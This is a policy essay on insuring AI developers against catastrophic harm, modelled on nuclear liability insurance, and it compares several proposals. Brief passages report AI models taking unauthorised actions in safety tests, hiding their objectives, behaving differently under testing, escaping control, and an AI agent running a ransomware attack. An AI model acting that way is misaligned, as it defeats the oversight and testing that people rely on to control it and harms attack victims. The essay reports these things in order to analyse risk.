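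Trout separates risks that insurers recognise but cannot quantify from risks they have not thought of. Insurers can charge more for a risk they know is uncertain, or limit their cover. Nuclear insurers did both. In the 2010s, by contrast, cyber losses surprised some insurers, who had not considered that their ordinary policies covered such losses.

AI poses both unpriced risks and unforeseen ones. Insurers plainly recognise that a catastrophe is possible. But according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of the risk from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, falls under ordinary policies that do not price it. The paper's co-authors include people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. This gap strengthens the case for a dedicated policy, since an insurer that writes one has at least noticed the risk. Such a policy still offers no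 protection against a kind of accident that neither the insurer nor the developer has imagined.

Trout and colleagues propose using safety test results in place of past losses. Such evidence is easier to gather for AI than for nuclear power, because a developer can run a model thousands of times and nobody can test thousands of reactors to meltdown. If a model completes 10,000 independent test tasks without a dangerous failure, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below 3 in 10,000. Tests can also reveal a high failure rate. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8 per cent.

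A popular model may perform a billion tasks. If it failed once in every ten million, it would fail 100 times, but 10,000 tests would be far too few to detect that failure rate. The tests must also resemble real use, and models can behave differently during testing. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

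Insurers may not be able to run the tests. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate developers' strongest models, because developers limited access to them and public tests had become too easy. An inspection clause like the one in the nuclear policy could solve the access problem, but not the problem of a model that behaves well only during tests.

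### Whether a few developers could support a specialist insurer

An insurer can survive with few customers, as American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) does. It collects less than $90 million a year from fewer than 60 reactor sites, and about $22 million of that covers its running costs and its members' profit. Five AI developers could match the $22 million by paying $4.4 million each, which is about 35 minutes of Anthropic's sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

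The developers could easily afford such an insurer, so its prices would hardly influence them. It would have to influence them through its inspections and its power to refuse cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would use such powers well, based on evidence from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking. According to CSIS's summary of their study, cyber insurers competed on price and coverage and paid less attention to customers' security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

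Some evidence points the other way. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits worried cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, standard. Insurers can easily ask about that precaution and customers can easily install it, but making a powerful model safe is much harder, and nobody can confirm it with a yes-or-no question.

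A single specialist insurer would avoid the price competition that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, but it would not automatically know more about its customers. CSIS argues that cyber insurers failed largely because they had no reliable way to see inside customers' systems, did not systematically pool their incident data and never agreed on standards an auditor could check. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. Even ANI, which has inspection rights and no competitors, has not always got its customers to follow its advice.

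The developers would also have to join. A company with $131 billion has little need to buy a $500 million policy from an insurer that wants to inspect it, and it could set up a captive insurer instead. The premise therefore depends on a law that requires developers to carry cover and stops them from meeting that requirement with a captive alone.

### Whether one accident would strike everyone at once

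Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. Their insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than $25 million. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and fail from the same defect, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but an insurer with $100 million could cover the independent failures and would be bankrupted by the shared one.

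Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers account for more than 80 per cent of the AI models that businesses use. A mistake by one of these suppliers could therefore cause losses at many businesses. Kalinich said insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Damage from a reactor accident is much more localized than damage from an AI failure, since a meltdown in Pennsylvania does not contaminate Texas. But an accident could still lead to a national shutdown, like Japan's after Fukushima, which would hit every reactor owner at once.

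The objection is strongest for insurers that cover businesses that use AI. If the law made each developer's policy pay for harm from its model, and ordinary policies excluded that harm, the 1,000 losses would become one very large claim on one policy. The insurers would know in advance the most they could lose. Nuclear insurers used the same combination of channelling and exclusions to stop one accident from triggering many policies.

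This protects the insurers more than the victims. In the example, a policy with a $500 million limit would cover only half of the $1 billion loss. Two developers could also fail together if they shared a supplier or a weakness that one attacker knew how to exploit. And an AI disaster could cause property damage and business losses that the same insurers had not excluded from their other policies.

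CSIS concludes that private insurers cannot absorb such linked losses alone and cites the Price-Anderson Act as an example of the federal government backing them. That description is out of date for large operating reactors, whose owners had replaced the government's indemnity by 1982. They could do so because there were 80 large reactors to share the cost, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers.

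### A regulator from the start, and designs that changed slowly

Nuclear insurers never had to decide alone whether a reactor was fit to run. The Atomic Energy Commission was licensing private reactors before the Price-Anderson Act, and the licence also makes the insurance compulsory in practice.

American AI developers do not need a similar licence. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to obtain outside audits, but neither state licenses the auditors, sets standards for their independence or attaches legal consequences to the results, according to CSIS. An AI insurer would have to investigate developers itself or rely on auditors the developers had chosen. If the insurer refused cover, the developer could keep operating unless a new law prevented it.

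Reactor designs also changed slowly enough for experience to remain useful. ANI rates a plant on its latest three years of data, and the plant will be almost the same next year. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in three years, growing about 500-fold. A developer's record with a model from three years earlier would be little help in judging its newest one.

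An insurer could respond with shorter policies and new tests for each model, but it would need to work much faster than ANI does. Anthropic says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. An inspector would have to understand work that the company's staff may no longer follow closely.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a criminal uses a developer's model to break into 5,000 companies, each of which loses $2 million. Their losses total $10 billion, more than 30 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Criminals have already done much of what such an attack requires, on a smaller scale. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware operation in which a person chose the target and an AI agent carried out the rest of the attack.

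An attack carried out with an AI model does not fit the assumption that insurers can trace the event to one firm. The nuclear policy covers terrorism, so a deliberate attack on a plant would not by itself rule out a claim. But a saboteur has to get past the guards at a particular plant, whereas an AI developer sells access to its model to the public. The attacker might use several models along with ordinary hacking tools, and a court might hold that the criminal, rather than the developer, caused the loss. The developer also has a reason to keep poor records, because they could be the best evidence of what its model did.

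The assumption that one accident won't affect everyone at once would also fail in this attack, because thousands of victims would file claims with their own cyber insurers in the same week. If the attacker worked for a foreign government, those insurers might cite their war exclusions and refuse to pay.

When a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, anyone can copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. A theft of secret weights would have much the same result.

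Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's openly available models. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is legally unsettled. Here too, the harm is hard to tie to one firm, but for a different reason. People may know exactly which model caused the harm and still disagree about whether its developer should be held responsible for what someone else did to it.

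Compulsory insurance through a specialist insurer is also harder to apply to models with public weights. The developer may be abroad, where an American insurance law would be hard to enforce, or may earn nothing from the copies that cause harm. A reactor would probably have to shut down if its insurer suspended cover, but every copy of a published model would keep running. An insurer could act only before publication, by testing the model and refusing to cover its release.

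The last case is a loss too large for anyone to compensate. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills one million people. At an assumed $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion. That is about 76 times Anthropic's money on hand and about nine times the $1.1 trillion surplus that Trout gives for all American property and casualty insurers.

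The losses from such a disaster would exceed a developer's assets, as the case for insurance assumes, but insurance could not make up for what liability fails to deter. If the yearly chance were one in 1,000, the average loss would be $10 billion a year. A rich developer might be able to pay a premium of that size, but no insurer could pay the claim. Once the damage exceeds both the policy and the company's assets, neither the insurer nor the company has a financial reason to stop it from growing. The nuclear system has the same gap above its liability limit, where victims depend on Congress for compensation, but after human extinction no one would be left to provide or receive it.

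Trout accepts that insurers cannot cover extinction but expects some of the precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce that risk as well. This is plausible where both could begin in the same way, for example with a model escaping its developer's control, but less so where no smaller accident would come first. Noema suggests punitive damages, which make a company pay more than the cost of the harm it has done. Courts would have to impose them after a smaller accident, because nobody could be sued after an extinction.

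## Proposals for layered insurance and insurer inspection of AI developers

Several writers have designed insurance schemes for AI disasters that would cost billions of dollars but leave victims able to seek compensation in court. Most of the schemes borrow from the Price-Anderson Act. The most detailed come from Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC sells insurance for AI agents and could profit from a law that required developers to buy coverage. Trout wrote the first scheme as an independent researcher and reports that AIUC did not fund the second.

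### Trout's two plans

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a special kind of liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the target, such as a power grid.

Liability would be strict, and it would be exclusive to the developer, so victims could not sue a hospital or software company that used the model. The international nuclear treaties make liability exclusive in this way, which is called legal channelling. The Price-Anderson Act does not, though Trout presents exclusive liability as the nuclear precedent.

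Finally, the proposal would cap liability well above what the developer could pay. Trout reasons that a company can never pay more than it has, so such a cap takes little from victims and lets insurers know the most they could lose. Trout thinks raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful.

Trout called for compulsory insurance but did not specify how much. In 2025, Trout estimated that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, so under a $200 billion cap, others would have to cover up to $180 billion. The 2024 plan relies on government reinsurance or indemnity for losses that insurers cannot cover.

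One of Trout's arguments for making insurance compulsory is the winner's curse. If every developer has to guess how dangerous its models are, the one that guesses lowest will tend to move fastest and win the market. A premium makes that developer pay now for a danger it would otherwise underestimate.

In the 2025 article, Trout proposed that only the few developers at the frontier be required to buy insurance, with each carrying at least about $2 billion in cover for specified catastrophes. The policy could not exclude attacks on infrastructure, biological and similar weapons, or failures that spread through many AI agents. The insurer would need a high financial rating, and a developer could not use a captive insurer.

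Trout contrasts this with a law that requires many companies to carry about $100 million of insurance each for all kinds of harm. Competing insurers would fill their policies with exclusions, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captive insurers.

After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few would sell several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. The market would probably fail at limits much above $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) charges about 0.22 per cent. A $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year if Trout's rates also applied to it.

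To get the larger policies written, Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening to make insurers form a joint underwriting association if the developers do not. The mutual would be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members, and it could borrow the members' engineers. Trout says ANI came about in much the same way as the forced association would. But insurers formed the nuclear pools voluntarily in 1956, a year before the Act, so ANI's record is not evidence that a forced pool would work.

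### Making developers pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes something like the second layer of nuclear insurance, without the first. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, took the idea from state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies pay the claims of a bankrupt competitor.

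The scheme has no cap. Courts would decide under ordinary law whether the first developer was liable, and Friedman concedes that the scheme would have little effect if they rarely held developers liable.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, whereas reactor owners all owe the same amount. A formula might estimate that risk from the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe no less. ANI's rating is at least meant to measure how well a plant is run.

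Sharing liability costs could make each developer less careful. Friedman's main remedy is to charge the other developers only after the responsible company has run out of money. But bankruptcy might pass that company's models and staff to a less careful owner. The law could instead set a fixed trigger for the other developers' payments and treat them as loans that the responsible company must repay.

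### Public money above the private layers

In their July 2026 paper, Trout and colleagues combine several sources of money. Ordinary insurers would pay first, followed by a mutual of AI developers and investors in catastrophe bonds, with the government on top. They think private markets could just about bear a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. (The paper has 37 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it.)

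Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money in advance and lose it if the specified disaster happens, so victims do not depend on anyone's ability to pay later. But the cover is expensive, and such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance.

In return for its promise, the government could charge premiums and demand better security. Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government give insurers summary scores, which no private inspector could produce, from its classified tests of, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

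The proposals for layered AI insurance describe the government as the third layer of the Price-Anderson system, but a guaranteed government backstop for AI would be closer to the federal indemnity that large reactors lost in 1982.

CSIS recommends a similar structure but would delay it. Congress would prepare the law and activate it only after a national database of AI incidents had shown which losses insurers could not cover. The law would specify the kind of model failure it applied to, the amount of loss that triggered it, and the official who would certify the event. CSIS quotes the July paper's rough sizes for the layers, which are $500 million for the private layer and the low tens of billions of dollars for the industry layer.

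CSIS argues that if the private market proves adequate, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. That is true for the Treasury, but a standing promise can make companies less careful even if they never claim on it. CSIS cites evidence that the federal terrorism programme has had this effect.

Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses Price-Anderson as its model and includes a pricing method. It covers emerging AI technologies more generally, with examples from health care and self-driving cars. Most accidents in those fields would be small and frequent enough for ordinary insurers to learn to price, so the case for a government backstop is weaker there.

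### Punitive damages for near misses

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) would require insurance only for harms that private companies can afford to pay for. For larger harms, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe the developer's conduct could have caused.

Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 1 in 20 chance of causing a small accident that reveals the danger. These odds are invented. To make the developer pay for the larger risk, a court would have to add this to the damages for each small accident:

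($1 trillion × 1/10,000) ÷ 1/20 = $2 billion

A rich developer can pay $2 billion, so it has a reason to stop the practice, and the scheme needs no cap. But the court has to know the chance of catastrophe to set the right award. If the chance were really 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $200 million. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's award would be 40 times the compensation if the small accident did $50 million of damage.

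The method works only if a near miss happens before the catastrophe and someone discovers it. It also provides no money for victims of the catastrophe itself. To compensate them, Weil suggests public backstops and shared liability among developers.

| Scheme | Who is liable | For what | Up to what sum | Who insures | Who inspects | Who pays above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, 2024 | The developer alone | Critical AI Occurrences | A cap well above its assets | Pooled insurers or a mutual | The insurers | Government |
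| Trout, 2025 | The developer | Specified catastrophes | Cover of $2 billion or more | A mutual or joint underwriting association | The same body | Government, in a form still to be designed |
| Friedman | The responsible developer, then the others | Catastrophes it cannot pay for | No cap | The other developers | The other developers | Nobody |
| Trout and colleagues | The developer, perhaps with the others | Catastrophes from frontier AI | Not fixed | Insurers, a mutual and bond investors | Insurers, the mutual and outside testers | Government |
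| CSIS | Whoever existing law holds liable | Certified failures of widely used models | Not fixed | Insurers, then the industry | Licensed auditors | Government |
| Weil | The developer | Harm it causes, and near misses | No cap; a minimum of cover | Private insurers | The insurers | Other developers or government |

### A hypothetical second layer with five developers

If Congress copied the nuclear second layer for AI and divided the same $15.8 billion equally among five developers, each would owe about $3.2 billion after a disaster, compared with $166 million for each reactor.

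The difference is smaller than it looks, because one company can own many reactors. An owner of 20 reactors would owe $3.3 billion. Anthropic could pay $3.2 billion out of the $131 billion it reportedly has on hand.

A newcomer would find it much harder to pay $3.2 billion. A June 2026 discussion draft of a federal AI bill counted developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue as large. For a company just over that line, the bill would be more than six years of revenue. Even if it could pay in yearly instalments, as reactor owners can, it would owe about $470 million a year. Congress could set shares by revenue or exempt small developers, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

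The established developers would have reasons both to welcome and to resist newcomers. A sixth member would cut each equal share to about $2.6 billion, which would help them if the new company were careful. But they would also benefit if a high charge kept competitors out.

If one developer defaulted, a fifth of the money would be missing. The developer most likely to default is the one that caused the disaster, since it would also face lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps an order to stop. The others might struggle to pay too if investors abandoned AI companies in general. Reactor owners face a similar danger from a national shutdown, but they do not depend on investors to fund rapid growth.

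The shared bill would give developers some reason to watch one another. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disaster that used up the layer, halving the risk at one competitor would save each of the others an average of about $1.6 million a year, enough to pay for a few engineers. At the 1 in 100,000 odds used earlier for reactors, the saving would be only about $16,000.

Competitors would also have a commercial reason to inspect one another's laboratories. A power company gains little from learning how another one maintains its pumps, but an AI developer could gain a great deal from seeing a competitor's next model, so an independent inspector working for all five would be safer.

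The $15.8 billion available from both nuclear layers would also fall far short in the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the two layers together would cover about 0.1% of a loss that size.

### The powers an inspector would need

ANI's inspections depend on a contract, a licensing system and a regulator that already inspects the same plants. An AI insurer would need substitutes for all three.

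| Power | What supports it at ANI | What is missing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The policy lets inspectors in at any time, and operators have no other insurer to turn to | Developers can refuse, because they need not buy the cover |
| Safety tests | Plants change slowly, and engineers know how they leak | An accepted test for catastrophic failures |
| Incident records | Federal rules require records such as workers' doses | A national duty to keep and report them |
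| Confidentiality | ANI keeps its findings private while the regulator publishes most of its own | A regulator that routinely inspects developers and publishes reports |
| Price adjustment | ANI can compare nearly 60 sites | Enough developers to compare, and premiums large enough to matter |
| Refusal of cover | A large reactor cannot legally run without cover | A law that stops an uninsured developer |

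Access is the easiest gap for Congress to close. According to CSIS, the June draft would require large developers to show licensed auditors unredacted material, with protection for trade secrets. If the law required developers to buy insurance, an insurer could demand the same access in its policy. Developers could still object that each outsider with access to a model might leak or steal it.

AIUC already requires its customers to meet a safety standard for AI agents and undergo outside tests every three months. Weil proposes that insurers also reassess a developer whenever it begins a major training run, publishes a model's weights or finds that a model has new capabilities. Such frequent checks suit AI better than ANI's three-year record does. But they are useful only if they measure the right thing, and Reddy argues in a blog post that insurers would first need standard safety tests and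 a better understanding of how models work internally.

CSIS proposes a federal incident database with two parts. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as American pilots do, in exchange for some protection from enforcement. A new law would require them to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

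The legal protection is important because a company's lawyers may otherwise hide an investigation's findings so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues point out this risk and report signs of it in cyber insurance.

Confidentiality involves the same trade-off between candour and outside scrutiny as it does at INPO, the nuclear industry's own evaluator. Weil proposes requiring AI insurers to disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones. This would probably make the assessments more honest, but developers might tell their insurers less.

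Premiums would hardly slow AI developers down. At its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in enough to cover a premium of $120 million to $200 million in about 16 to 27 hours. Trout replies, correctly, that even a crude premium, based on a company's size and the uses of its models, would make developers pay more as they deployed more, but the amount would still be small compared with their sales.

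Refusing cover would be an insurer's strongest power and also the hardest to use. If the law barred uninsured developers from training or releasing models, a single insurer could halt one of the country's leading AI companies by refusing to cover it, and would come under great pressure to insure it anyway. Trout also regards a halt to AI development because insurance is unavailable as a bad outcome.

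### Insurers or licensed auditors

CSIS would give most of the inspection work to independent verification organisations, which are private auditors with a government licence. Its sponsor, Fathom, promotes the idea. Weil, a co-author of the July paper, objects that developers would choose and pay their auditors, recreating the credit rating agencies' conflict of interest.

CSIS replies that auditors would need a public licence and, under the Ohio and Connecticut plans, could not own shares in the companies they checked. An insurer relying on an audit would still have its own money at risk. Weil answers that a government able to tell good audits from lenient ones would have little need for private auditors.

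Both sides cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American company that certifies electrical goods. Weil points out that fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned, and that it earned its authority while it answered to them. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but their customers want products that will not hurt them. An AI developer's customers put less pressure on it if its model mostly endangers other people.

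Weil's argument relies on competition to make insurers price accurately, but a developer that can choose its insurer can also look for a lenient one. Trout wants a single insurer for this reason. Weil also concedes that insurers, like ANI, would have little reason to accurately assess losses far above their policy limits.

### A cap, a lobby and a substitute for regulation

Critics usually object that a cap subsidises the industry, as they say the nuclear cap does. Trout answers that a cap above the developer's assets changes little, but this holds only while the cap stays above them. A cap of $16.3 billion, the present nuclear total, would let a developer with $131 billion in assets keep about $115 billion that victims could otherwise claim. A cap of $200 billion would avoid this for now, but Congress would have to raise it as the companies grew.

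A government backstop raises the same objection. Tran questions using public money to underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. Trout and colleagues reply that the government would have to help after a disaster anyway, so it should charge in advance for the promise of help. This is a good argument for a fee only if the fee reflects the risk, which the old charge for nuclear indemnity did not.

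Another worry is that insurers would lobby for weak laws in order to pay fewer claims. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more against an insured defendant, and that a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence.

These replies concern the size of damages more than the strength of safety rules. Trout acknowledges elsewhere that a single insurer might prefer low industry standards if courts judged negligence by them, because higher standards would expose more of its customers to lawsuits. Strict liability would remove that motive. But developers would still own a mutual insurer, and they have their own reasons to oppose regulation.

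Congress might also see private inspection as a reason not to build a capable regulator. Trout considers this a serious concern but replies that private and public regulation can support each other, since companies behave better when they expect the government to step in. The nuclear case fits that reply, but the nuclear regulator came before the insurers, and in AI the insurers might come first.

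### Whether competitors may pool their risks

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. They want to represent subscribers across the country.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the four companies allegedly made their agreement largely in public on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

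Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that companies do not need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for one.

A mutual of AI developers could face a similar complaint, although this suit is not about insurance. The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust law where states regulate it. The exemption would probably help a mutual that only set premiums and paid claims, but it does not cover boycotts. If the law required developers to carry insurance and the mutual refused to cover a member with poor safeguards, that member could say its competitors had shut it down.

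Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a court challenge, but suggests writing an antitrust exemption into any law on shared liability.

There are also smaller remedies. Congress could copy an existing exemption, which Lawfare describes, for companies that share information about cyber threats. Regulators could announce that they would weigh the benefits of joint safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating such cooperation as automatically illegal. In February 2026, they asked for comments on new guidance, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to protect joint work on AI safety and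 cybersecurity.

An insurance law could avoid much of the problem by setting the payments itself and giving inspections to a body the developers do not control. Reactor owners pay into the second layer because federal law requires it, not because they agreed among themselves to share the cost.

### What the bills of 2026 would require

None of the main American AI bills of 2026 appears to require developers to buy catastrophe insurance. The closest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Weil writes that connecting those audits to insurance would take an amendment.

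States have also concentrated on audits. Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations in a trial from July 2027, and companies that pass their checks will be able to use the result as evidence in court. An Ohio bill would go further and presume that a company with a valid certificate was not liable, unless the victim could prove serious misconduct. The Ohio bill was still in committee in early August, and California's version failed.

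Other proposals would change who is liable without requiring anyone to buy insurance. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025 that would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective products.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable, without a cap, for disasters that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable disasters for five years. Developers also could not use contracts to pass this liability to their customers. Without compulsory insurance, victims could collect only what the developers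 had.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose. The bill would protect a developer from some lawsuits over such disasters if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The nuclear industry also got protection from lawsuits, but in exchange reactor operators had to carry insurance that would pay the victims.
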